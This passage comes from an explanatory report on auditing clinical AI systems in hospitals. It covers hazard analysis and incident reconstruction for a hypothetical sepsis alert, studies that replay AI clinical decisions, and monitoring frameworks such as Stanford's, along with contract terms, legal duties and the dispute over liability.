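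For each action, Thomas (2020) asks in *STPA Introduction* whether harm could follow if nobody takes it, if someone takes it when they shouldn't, if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if it stops too soon. The answers for the sepsis alert might look like this.

| Action | Missing | Wrong | Mistimed | Cut short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alerts the nurse | A rule blocks new alerts after a dismissal | Alert names the wrong patient | Message arrives after the nurse's shift has ended | Message disappears once opened, before anyone examines the patient |
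| Nurse calls the doctor | Two nurses each assume the other has called | Nurse reports an old blood pressure | Nurse waits for the ward round | Nurse gives up after one unanswered call |
| Doctor orders an antibiotic | Doctor blames the fever on surgery | Patient is allergic to the drug | Nurse gives the drug before taking blood cultures | The order expires after one dose |

The auditors then look for the cause of each entry. The paging server sends every message to the nurse on the staffing list within a minute, as its specification requires. Nurses change shifts at 07:00, but the staffing office updates the list at 07:20, as it agreed to do. Between those times, the alert goes to nurses who have gone home. The software also gets no signal that a message has gone unopened, so it never alerts anyone else.

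Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied the method to several systems, including a planned Dutch sepsis alert for premature babies. They found that the software's role depends on hospital policy. The alert only advises doctors if they may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the software in effect controls their decisions and a false alarm becomes more dangerous. They add that a model may change, through retraining or wider use, faster than the safeguards around it, a cause of harm that older uses of the method seldom covered. Hospitals should therefore repeat the analysis after a major update.

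### What each method finds in the same alert

The algorithmic audit found the patients on beta-blockers because it tested the model's outputs against diagnoses. System-theoretic analysis might have identified a missing alert as a possible failure, but it would not have shown which patients were affected or how many. System-theoretic analysis found the shift-change fault by comparing three schedules that were each sensible alone. Auditors who examined only the model's errors would have missed that fault, because the model had scored the affected patients correctly.

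The methods overlap, since Liu and colleagues also tell auditors to map the clinical pathway and its safeguards. A team that knew the ward well could have found the shift-change fault that way. But a list organised by component encourages people to ask how each part might break, so they could miss a fault like this one, where no part had broken.

There is little evidence on which method finds more. Rismani and colleagues did not run a second method on their systems, and for the sepsis alert they relied mainly on a published paper and one preliminary meeting with the alert's developers. In *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) rate system-theoretic analysis above three other approaches at covering how people and AI interact, but this is their own judgement of a method they chose. Their analysis produced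 rules such as "Clinician must not rely too heavily" on the system, which nobody can test as written. An auditor could replace that rule with a limit on the harmful switching rate.

Hospitals have used both kinds of analysis in radiotherapy. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* found six studies that used the system-theoretic method. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* cites a professional report that found errors in radiotherapy came more often from workflow than from equipment or software. This is a good reason to include the ward in any analysis of an alert.

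*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes this analysis as labour-intensive and says it needs experts. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* reports a core team of eight for one radiotherapy machine: four physicists who led the analysis, and two physicists and two radiation therapists from the hospital. A hospital with fewer specialists could start with the three actions in the table above and leave the rest of the diagram for later.

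### Reconstructing an incident

After a patient is harmed, auditors work backwards from the harm. Suppose a 58-year-old man at the imaginary hospital goes into intensive care with sepsis at 14:10. The auditors join the logs and list events from last to first.

| Time | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 12:55 | Nurse gives the first antibiotic dose | Medication record |
| 12:30 | Doctor orders it | Order history |
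| 12:04 | Day nurse opens an alert that fired at 12:00 | Paging log |
| 09:40 | Day nurse corrects the 07:20 pulse from 88 to 118 | EHR change history |
| 07:30 | Score falls to 54 | Inference log |
| 07:20 | Day nurse enters a pulse of 88 | EHR change history |
| 07:15 | Score of 62; message goes to the night nurse, who has left | Inference and paging logs |

Starting from the patient keeps the auditors from stopping at the first fault they find. If they had started with the software, they might have closed the case after seeing that an alert fired at 12:00 and that staff answered it in four minutes.

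To find out why no alert fired between 07:30 and 12:00, the auditors have to restore the system as it was that morning, with the same model version, threshold, alert rules and staffing list, and the patient data that had reached the model by then. The current chart shows a pulse of 118 at 07:20, but this is a later correction of the original entry, 88. With 118, the model gives a score of 66, and an auditor who relied on the current chart would wrongly conclude that the score had been high enough for an alert and that the software had failed to send it. With 88, version 3.2 gives 54, which matches the log and is good evidence that the auditors have restored the right version and data. The correction had no effect because the data feed sends new entries but not changes to old ones.

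The auditors then rerun the case, changing one thing at a time. With the correct pulse, the alert would have reached the day nurse at 07:30, four and a half hours earlier than it did. With an up-to-date staffing list, she would have received the 07:15 alert. The reruns can't show that she would have acted on either alert, or that the man would have stayed out of intensive care.

One case doesn't show how common a fault is, so the auditors search for similar cases. If 38 patients in the past year had their first alert at 07:00 or 07:15, all 38 messages went to nurses whose shifts had ended.

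People who know that a patient did badly tend to judge the care more harshly. Auditors can reduce this hindsight bias by giving reviewers the record in stages, so that reviewers decide what they would have done at 07:30 before they see what happened at 12:00.

Incidents that involve an agent are harder to reconstruct, because a language model can give different answers to the same request. The auditors need the agent's original text, its search results and the exact model version, and should run the request many times. If the agent leaves out a drug allergy in 6 of 20 reruns, the fault will probably recur. If it includes the allergy in all 20, it could still leave it out about 14% of the time. If the vendor has withdrawn the model, the auditors have only the saved text to work from.

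### Replaying past cases in stages

Two studies from November 2026 replay past cases to check how an AI system reached its answer. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used 300 cases: 96 heart patients at a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 at an American one, and 108 written cases from a public test set. They divided each case into stages. At each stage, they gave the AI only the evidence available by then, without the treating doctors' opinions and plans, and the AI recommended tests, treatment and where the patient should go next.

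Reviewers rated every decision for validity, from 2 (acceptable) to 0 (unacceptable), and for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). The two scores can differ because an unjustified test may do no harm, while a defensible treatment may still carry a risk. Chen and colleagues counted a decision as potentially unsafe if it scored 2 or 3 for harm. The table covers only replays in which the final diagnosis was acceptable.

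| Source of cases | At least one potentially unsafe decision | At least one unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| American hospital | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| Written cases | 39.6% | 24.3% |

A correct diagnosis at discharge is therefore little evidence that the decisions in the days before it were safe. The most common fault at the Chinese hospital was leaving out an urgent action. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, which reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its replays there, made a potentially unsafe decision in 35.2% of those.

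These percentages depend partly on how many decisions a case contains, since each decision is another chance to go wrong. At the Chinese hospital, 23% to 29% of individual decisions were potentially unsafe, depending on the stage. The main results don't include this rate for the doctors who treated these patients, so we can't tell from them whether the AI was more dangerous than ordinary care. No patient received the AI's advice, so the ratings describe what might have happened if someone had followed it.

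Chen and colleagues also tested how the AI responds to objections by taking 150 first errors and continuing each case from the same point with different feedback. The AI fixed the error 24.8% of the time when told only that the decision was not accepted, and 73.6% of the time when given an explanation of the problem and the right action. But a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem followed within two stages of 30.2% of the explained corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. The corrections themselves were rarely at fault, and the AI may have kept applying them after new results made them out of date. At the imaginary hospital, a doctor who rejects a pended order should be able to give the agent a reason, and should also check its next few proposals.

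Rating thousands of decisions by hand is slow, so a language model rated all of them and clinicians rated a sample. The model rated 50.0% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% for the clinicians. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The headline figures above come from the clinicians' ratings, weighted to represent all the replays. Those ratings are also an uncertain standard, because when all ten annotators rated the same 50 errors for harm, their agreement was only 0.16 on a similar scale. An auditor can use a language model to choose which cases clinicians should read, but shouldn't publish its harm ratings without correcting them.

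### Recording the options at each step

Most agents explain a decision in text, which may leave out the finding that led to it. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, an agent that produces no text. At each step, its model assigns a probability to every option on a list, such as possible diagnoses. A separate program applies fixed rules to those probabilities. For example, it orders a test if the probability that the patient needs it is at least 0.5. The software saves the question, the patient data at that moment, the probabilities and the rule.

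In one replayed case, the estimated probability of a blood clot in the lung was 0.45 after a scan of the abdomen and 0.96 after a scan of the chest. A reviewer can also remove a result and run the step again. In 37 patients with pancreatitis, removing two enzyme tests lowered diagnostic accuracy by 54 percentage points, while removing any other source of information made no difference. Rerunning a step this way gives better evidence of what the agent relied on than an explanation it writes afterwards.

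Decision2Care was right in 86.5% of 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases, compared with 86.1% to 91.7% for three versions of an agent that writes text. It took a median of 2.2 seconds per case, while the text-writing versions took over 90, so reviewers have time to repeat a case many times.

Four of the agent's 269 confident diagnoses were wrong. In all four, its confidence had jumped after a single imaging report. Without that report, it reached the right diagnosis in three. In the fourth, an ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder, and the agent adopted that diagnosis for a patient with pancreatitis. It had not ordered the enzyme tests. When Bao and colleagues added one of the results, the diagnosis stayed wrong, but the agent's confidence fell low enough that it would have passed the case to a clinician.

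Four errors are too few to show that reviewers can usually trace a mistake this way. The agent can choose only from the options on its lists. Its saved probabilities show which evidence changed a decision, but not whether the change was medically sound. Bao and colleagues did not test how well the agent's confidence matches its accuracy, which a hospital would need to know before setting a cut-off. All the diagnostic cases came from past records at one American hospital, and nobody has yet studied whether clinicians would use the agent's saved records.

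A language model worked well as a judge of the text agents' diagnoses in this study. When Bao and colleagues checked it on Decision2Care's 546 answers, it agreed with a fixed matching rule every time. This task, deciding whether two names mean the same disease, is much easier than judging whether a delay could have hurt someone.

Hospitals can use part of this approach for agents that write text. If the imaginary hospital's agent wrongly recommends a blood thinner, auditors can rerun the request 20 times with all the saved inputs and 20 times with one document removed. If the recommendation appears 15 times with an old clinic letter and twice without it, the letter is the likely source.

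### Reports of real incidents

In August, ECRI (2026), an American patient-safety nonprofit, published a survey of 124 people, most of them in charge of quality, safety, risk or compliance. Thirty-one per cent said they had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% said they had not and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

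These are percentages of people, not of outputs. A respondent who saw one bad note counts the same as one who saw 200, and the survey doesn't show how many outputs their hospitals produced. People who had seen a problem may also have been more likely to answer. On the other hand, nobody can report an error they failed to notice, and the large share who were unsure suggests that many hospitals aren't checking for errors. The survey is good evidence that such errors reach patients, but it can't show how often.

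ECRI says that no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients. It has therefore extended its Problem Reporting Network, a free and confidential service dating from 1972, to cover AI. Staff can report an error whether it reached a patient or someone caught it first. ECRI investigates each report, shares its findings with the sender, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if it identifies a risk. Liu and colleagues also urge hospitals to report near misses, because another hospital may lack the safeguard that caught the error.

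A count of reports has no denominator. Even with one, hospitals would be hard to compare, because staff at some notice more errors or are more willing to report them. A hospital that trains its staff to report errors may see its count rise from 5 to 40 with no change in the software.

Some live services have firmer counts. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 safety study of an AI tool in African primary care, by a team that included several of the Penda researchers. The study identified 115 actively harmful recommendations, 67 (58%) of which reached the final clinical record. That percentage shows how often clinicians failed to stop a harmful recommendation. To learn how often the tool makes one, an auditor would also need the number of visits the researchers checked. An entry in the record doesn't prove that the patient received the treatment or came to harm, so the auditor would have to follow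 those 67 cases to the pharmacy and the patient.

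## Who carries out the audit, what the law requires and what happens after a finding

A hospital can audit a clinical AI system itself, rely on the vendor's checks or bring in an outside body. The hospital, the vendor and the outside body have access to different evidence and have different stakes in the result.

| Auditor | Evidence within reach | Interest in the result | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
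| Hospital | Charts, orders, paging logs and staff, but often not the model's inputs or scores | Chose the system and may share the blame for harm | Clinicians' time |
| Vendor | Inference logs, version history and results from other customers, but seldom what happened at the bedside | Sells the product | Staff time, which it may pass on in the price |
| Outside body | Whatever the hospital and the vendor hand over | Few ties, unless the party it examines also pays it | A fee, plus the hospital's time to gather records |

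An in-house audit is more credible if the staff who carry it out neither chose the system nor run it. Outside reviewers can then reread a random tenth of the cases without seeing the in-house verdicts. At the imaginary hospital, they would reread 30 of the 300 charts checked for missed sepsis. If they disagreed with the in-house doctors on more than three, they would read the other 270.

Many hospitals do far less. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of US practice, cites a national sample in which only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it. Most institutions in the interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* used improvised methods. One executive recalled that about five years earlier nobody had monitored anything, so his hospital began with an annual check. Vendors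 don't reliably make up for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a post-deployment monitoring plan for only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA.

### Closed products and contract terms

Vendors usually sell their models as closed products. The hospital sees the score on the screen but often does not see the input values, the model version or the scores that stayed below the alert threshold.

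Auditors can partly work around this by comparing the product with other models. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for software that detects bleeding on brain scans. Five separately designed models analyze the same scan, and the monitor reports how many agree with the product. If the product flags a bleed and only one of the five agrees, the radiologist knows to look again.

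In a test on nearly 3,000 scans, warnings about doubtful positive results improved accuracy regardless of how common bleeds were. Warnings about doubtful negative results helped a little where bleeds were common, but false alarms often outweighed the gain where bleeds were rare. The monitor was less reliable for some groups of patients, and each new task needs its own set of labelled scans. Fang and colleagues built the monitor they recommend to policymakers, and they acknowledge that uncertainty is only one thing to check. Five more models could not show that the sepsis alert had used an hour-old pulse.

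Auditors need the product's own records, which a hospital has the most power to demand before it signs or renews a contract.

| What the hospital often can't see | Contract term that would fix it |
|---|---|
| What the model received | A log of every run, including those below the threshold, with inputs, output, time and version |
| When the model changed | Notice before each update, with a change log and new test results |
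| Faults at other hospitals | Prompt reports of incidents from all of the vendor's customers |
| How the vendor calculates its figures | Written definitions, and the right to send in an outside auditor |
| What an old version would have done | Access to retired versions for a fixed time, or a duty to rerun cases on request |
| Anything after the contract ends | Export of all logs in a readable format |

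Several of these terms require things that the Royal College of Radiologists' *Practical guidance to Post-market surveillance of Artificial Intelligence tools*, a British draft, lists only as questions for suppliers. The draft also suggests asking who produces the monitoring data when one company supplies the model and another supplies the platform it runs on. *AI liability*, an opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review, calls version histories and time-stamped records a bare minimum, because without them neither a hospital's own review nor a court can determine what caused the harm. A hospital that exchanges data with others could also require the labels and provenance records in HL7's guide.

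### Duties to keep records and duties to examine them

A hospital can store every log the law requires without ever examining them, so auditors should distinguish rules about keeping records from rules about examining them.

| Rule | What someone must keep or show | What someone must examine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US HIPAA Security Rule | Records of activity in systems that hold patient data | Those records, regularly, for security | In force |
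| US certification rule for EHRs | 31 facts about each predictive tool | Nothing | Ends 28 December 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Automatic logs, for at least six months | The system's operation | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK radiation regulations | A register of software that helps interpret scans | Nothing, under the register duty | In force since October 2024 |
| Royal College of Radiologists' draft | An inventory of AI tools | Outputs, errors and effects on care | Professional advice |

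The HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals to record and review activity in systems that hold electronic health data, but its purpose is to protect that data. A hospital that searches its logs for staff who look up their neighbours' records can comply without checking whether its sepsis alert works. In January 2025, the US government proposed a stricter version of the rule, so hospitals should check which version applies.

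The certification rule applies to companies that make EHR software. It has never obliged a hospital to read the 31 facts.

The FDA regulates medical devices, and US law exempts some decision-support software from that category. Exempt software must not analyse medical images, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for its recommendations themselves. An imaging triage tool is therefore a device, but a sepsis alert may be exempt. The FDA's revised guidance of January 2026 keeps this test but is more lenient towards software that gives one recommendation instead of several options. The guidance affects which products the agency reviews but doesn't change how hospitals monitor them. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, notes that the Epic Sepsis Model came into use as decision support without FDA clearance, which left its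 oversight to hospitals. Even a cleared device can change. As Becker's Hospital Review explains, FDA guidance from August 2025 lets manufacturers plan updates in advance, so auditors need to know which version was in use on a given day.

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, such as a hospital. According to Cognizant's summary of Article 26, a hospital using high-risk AI must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months, and report serious incidents immediately. The hospital must keep only the logs it controls, which may exclude everything on a vendor's server. Six months is also too short for a yearly audit, because an auditor who arrives in December may find no logs from before June.

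Article 72 requires providers to monitor their products on the market. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes that this monitoring cover how often doctors override the system and whether staff follow its instructions. A provider can't observe either without the hospital's help, so the paper recommends that the purchase agreement state who collects which data. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, adds that riskier systems need more frequent checks and suggests external audits or peer review.

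These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act itself lists, such as triage of emergency patients, and the later is for AI in products that already need outside approval under other EU laws, including many medical devices.

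In Britain, the radiation regulations require each provider to register the company, brand and current version of its imaging software, along with the years it installed the product and the current version. The rule covers only images made with ionising radiation, so the imaginary hospital would have to register its head CT tool but not a similar MRI tool or the sepsis alert.

The Royal College of Radiologists recommends much more. It says a department should name one person to report regularly to the clinical director. The department should also compare the AI's outputs with pathology results or patients' outcomes, and track where radiologists disagree with the AI. In the college's sample audit of software that detects collapsed lungs, the department hides the AI's results before launch and counts the missed cases that the AI would have caught. After launch, it checks whether emergency doctors'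 notes mention the condition more often. Manufacturers have separate monitoring duties. The draft gives October 2024 as the start date for these duties, but the regulations took effect in June 2025.

None of these laws clearly requires a hospital to follow patients from the data a system read to the treatment they received, so most hospitals that do this will be acting on their own policy.

### The Stanford framework

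Stanford Health Care, a Californian health system, has such a policy. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for checking whether the software runs and gets its data (integrity), whether its outputs are accurate (performance) and whether it still benefits patients or staff (impact). Each system has a written plan that specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do.

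*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford monitors ChatEHR, which connects language models to patients' records. One of ChatEHR's seven automatic tasks looks for inpatients who may qualify for hospice (end-of-life) care. According to the Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* page, this task screens 600 charts to find 10 to 40 eligible patients.

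For integrity, the team logs the number of charts processed, errors and response times. It also periodically re-extracts some test patients' records and compares them with saved copies, which can reveal a changed data feed even when the software reports no error. For performance, clinicians record whether they agree that a flagged patient may be suitable now or later. They agreed in 81% of cases. The team also reruns a set of charts with clinicians' answers whenever a company updates or retires the underlying model. For impact, the team tracks referrals. Of the patients they had confirmed, clinicians referred 20% to inpatient hospice care.

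Out of 100 flagged patients with a recorded verdict, clinicians would confirm 81 and refer about 16. The 81% does not account for eligible patients the software missed, and clinicians may agree more readily if they read the model's reasoning before making up their own minds. The 16 referrals are hard to interpret without a comparison, because doctors might have referred some of these patients anyway. Shah and colleagues estimate that the task saves 6,570 hours a year, or 18 hours a day, but this time is saved only if staff would otherwise have read all those charts.

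The right target depends on the task. For the software that looks for infections after surgery, Stanford's target is for only 10% of flagged cases to be confirmed, because it wants to miss very few infections. Some of the seven tasks have no performance figure because the hospital introduced them before it collected feedback consistently.

Stanford's monitoring software, described in *Trust but verify* (Keyes, 2025), splits a model's text into individual claims and has another model check each one against the chart. A report for August 2025 showed that GPT-4o mini made unsupported claims far more often than the other two models, and the team recommended dropping it. Users' ratings would have been a weaker guide. In a later sample of 719 summaries, Shah and colleagues estimated an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, yet only about 5% of users gave any feedback, and two-thirds of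 it was positive.

The imaginary hospital could write a similar plan for its sepsis alert.

| Part | Measure | Review | Who acts | Agreed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Share of filed lactate results that reach the model | Daily, by software | Data-feed manager | Below 95%: repair the feed, and warn the wards if this takes over four hours |
| Performance | Share of flagged patients with a discharge diagnosis of sepsis | Monthly | Lead analyst | Below 30%: find the cause within a week |
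| Impact | Share of patients with sepsis whose treatment changes after a timely alert | Every six months | Lead doctor for sepsis | Below 8%: redesign the alert or withdraw it |

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement describes organisations that make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT professional jointly responsible for each model. Together they have the necessary knowledge, but each may assume that another will act, so the hospital should also name one person who can switch the system off, including at night.

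### Setting thresholds before the result

If a hospital sets its limits for acceptable performance only after a bad result, the people who bought the system can argue that the result is good enough. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommended defining failure in advance and planning how to remove a system safely, including when its vendor goes out of business.

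Dolin and colleagues propose treating changed data and worse performance as separate statistical tests. One common measure of changed data is the population stability index, or PSI:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 60% of the imaginary hospital's patients usually have a normal lactate, 30% have a raised one and 10% have no result. In a bad winter, the shares might be 50%, 40% and 10%, which gives a PSI of 0.05. If the feed then fails on some wards, the shares might become 40%, 20% and 40%, which gives a PSI of 0.54 compared with the usual shares. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* suggests an alarm above 0.25, which the failed feed would trigger but the bad winter would not. The PSI measures only how much the data have changed, so somebody still has to find out why.

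A higher alarm threshold catches more real declines in performance but also causes more false alarms. The sepsis alert flags about 167 patients a month, of whom 35% normally have sepsis. If the threshold is 30%, chance alone will set off the alarm in about one month in ten. If the true share fell to 25%, there would be about a 94% chance of an alarm in the first month. Lowering the threshold to 25% would almost eliminate false alarms, but the hospital would have only about an even chance of noticing the same fall that month. The hospital can use both thresholds, so that a result below 30% starts an investigation and one below 25% also restricts the alert until the analysts have an explanation. Neither should lead automatically to withdrawal of the alert, because successful early treatment can also lower the figure.

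### Fix, restrict, pause or withdraw

*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of monitoring studies, found that results were easier to act on when a hospital had already decided how to respond to them and who would be responsible. The Digital Medicine Society recommends pausing a model first, then recalibrating it, then retiring it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* instead proposes matching the response to the risk, which avoids switching off a useful system for a minor fault.

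| Decision | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fix | The cause is known and patients are safe meanwhile | The feed doesn't send corrected pulse readings |
| Restrict | The system fails for a group that staff can identify | The sepsis score is too low in patients on beta-blockers |
| Pause | Harm could be serious and nobody knows the cause | The agent puts wrong doses into pended orders |
| Withdraw | The system can't be repaired, or works as designed but changes little | Staff act on hardly any alerts after two redesigns |

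Sometimes the better remedy is to change something other than the software. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a hospital whose triage tool moved abnormal head CTs to the top of the list but wasn't approved for children. A child with a brain haemorrhage waited several hours for a report. The radiographer had seen the abnormality during the scan but didn't tell anyone, assuming that the tool would prioritise it. The hospital kept the tool for adults and changed the worklist so that every child's head CT goes to the top. This protects children, but adults' scans now wait behind every child's, including the normal ones. An auditor should measure the delay to adults as well.

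Before pausing a system, the hospital needs to know what staff will do without it. While the sepsis alert is off, nurses could calculate NEWS2 from each set of vital signs and call a doctor if the score is above an agreed threshold, although NEWS2 flagged only about two-thirds of deteriorations in the study by Edelson and colleagues. The hospital also has to tell every shift that the alert is off, because a nurse who doesn't know may be reassured by the lack of alerts. Without the imaging triage tool, radiologists read scans in order of arrival unless a doctor phones to ask for one sooner. When the agent is off, doctors write their own notes, and someone has to check its unsigned orders and pause the rules that its earlier entries could still trigger.

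Pausing the system can also delay treatment. Timely alerts led to changes in treatment for 108 patients in a little over a year, or about two a week. A four-week pause could delay changes for about seven patients, though doctors would make some of those changes anyway. If the fault affects only patients on beta-blockers, restricting the alert is probably safer than switching it off for everyone. Before restarting a paused system, the hospital should run the repaired version in silent mode and check it on the cases that exposed the fault.

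Hospitals may find it hardest to withdraw a system that does no obvious harm. In Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), Stanford's chief medical information officer argues for ending unsuccessful uses quickly. He says senior executives sit on its AI oversight committees themselves rather than delegating the work, which makes such decisions easier to carry out.

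### The dispute over responsibility

In late 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) tried to limit doctors' share of the blame when clinical AI harms patients. Its issue brief assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA argues that doctors can't be the last barrier against harm when they don't control how others build and install the software. On 9 November it adopted a liability policy, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. It wants laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice, and wants vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

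Companies and commentators on hospital management also divide responsibility three ways, but they leave more of it with the clinician. Cognizant says clinicians make the final decision and remain professionally responsible for it, but concedes that they can hardly be held responsible for hidden defects if they can't see the system's confidence level. The opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review says hospitals should be accountable for choosing, testing and installing a product, and clinicians for checking its output in proportion to the risk. The AMA represents doctors and Cognizant sells technology services, so each has an interest in how responsibility is divided.

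The AMA's August framework with the Digital Medicine Society makes physicians responsible for ensuring that AI is implemented safely, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. This is hard to reconcile with the AMA's own argument that much of implementation is outside physicians' control.

Defining a defect is the harder problem. Even a good sepsis alert produces many false alarms, so a false alarm may not make the product defective. If the law protects every doctor who rejects the AI's advice, a patient may have nobody to hold liable when that advice was right.

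An AMA framework from October offers a more useful test. It assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, as Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. It isn't binding, but auditors can apply it to their findings. The hospital controlled the staffing list that sent alerts to nurses who had gone home, while the vendor built the model that gave low scores to patients on beta-blockers. Once the hospital's auditors have found the model's fault, the hospital also knows about it and is responsible for any decision to leave the alert unchanged.

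A hospital might therefore fear that a written finding will count against it in court. But avoiding audits would leave patients at risk and the hospital with no record of having tried to protect them. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* reports that the AMA supports auditing AI-driven clinical review tools every year and after significant changes.

Courts often have little specific law to apply. Only four countries had liability standards for AI errors in a World Health Organization survey of Europe published in November 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Because it deals with the maker's liability for defects, it won't determine what a hospital owes a patient when an alert about the patient goes to the wrong phone.

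### The cost for small hospitals

Small hospitals can reasonably object that they can't afford this much auditing. Keyes and colleagues list effort and cost among the main obstacles for health systems with limited resources, and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement says that most health systems lack the staff and money for full monitoring. Stanford, by contrast, has data scientists in its IT department and researchers nearby.

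A small hospital also pays almost as much for an audit as a large one. To estimate how many cases a system misses, a hospital with 2,000 admissions a year has to review almost as many charts as one with 20,000. If two doctors review the same 300 charts and each spends 15 minutes per chart, the review takes 150 hours in total. At $120 an hour, the rate Shah and colleagues use for physicians, it costs $18,000, or 90 cents per admission at the larger hospital and $9 at the smaller one.

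Ten small hospitals with the same product could share the work, with each reviewing 30 charts and paying $1,800. But the combined results can hide a fault at one hospital. If nine of them miss sepsis in 1% of unflagged patients and the tenth misses it in 10% because its lactate feed is broken, the combined rate is only 1.9%. So each hospital still has to check its own data feeds and message delivery. It can do much of this with test patients, which take far less of doctors' time than chart reviews.

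Several proposals would have organisations share part of the auditing work. The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, describes an approach that combines periodic retesting on existing data with registries that pool results from many health systems. The Royal College of Radiologists already runs a register that lets British hospitals find others with the same tool and compare audit findings. Fang and colleagues want vendors to enable monitoring as a condition of deployment, and suggest that the American College of Radiology include monitoring in the AI accreditation process it is developing. Two of the 19 governance frameworks reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* proposed a national system for monitoring safety after products reach the market.

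Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* describes a free, open-source framework from Stanford for judging whether a tool is worth using, but a hospital still needs people to apply it. A hospital that can't afford to monitor five systems could buy two and monitor those properly. If it can't check even one, it has to include an outside audit in the price of the software.
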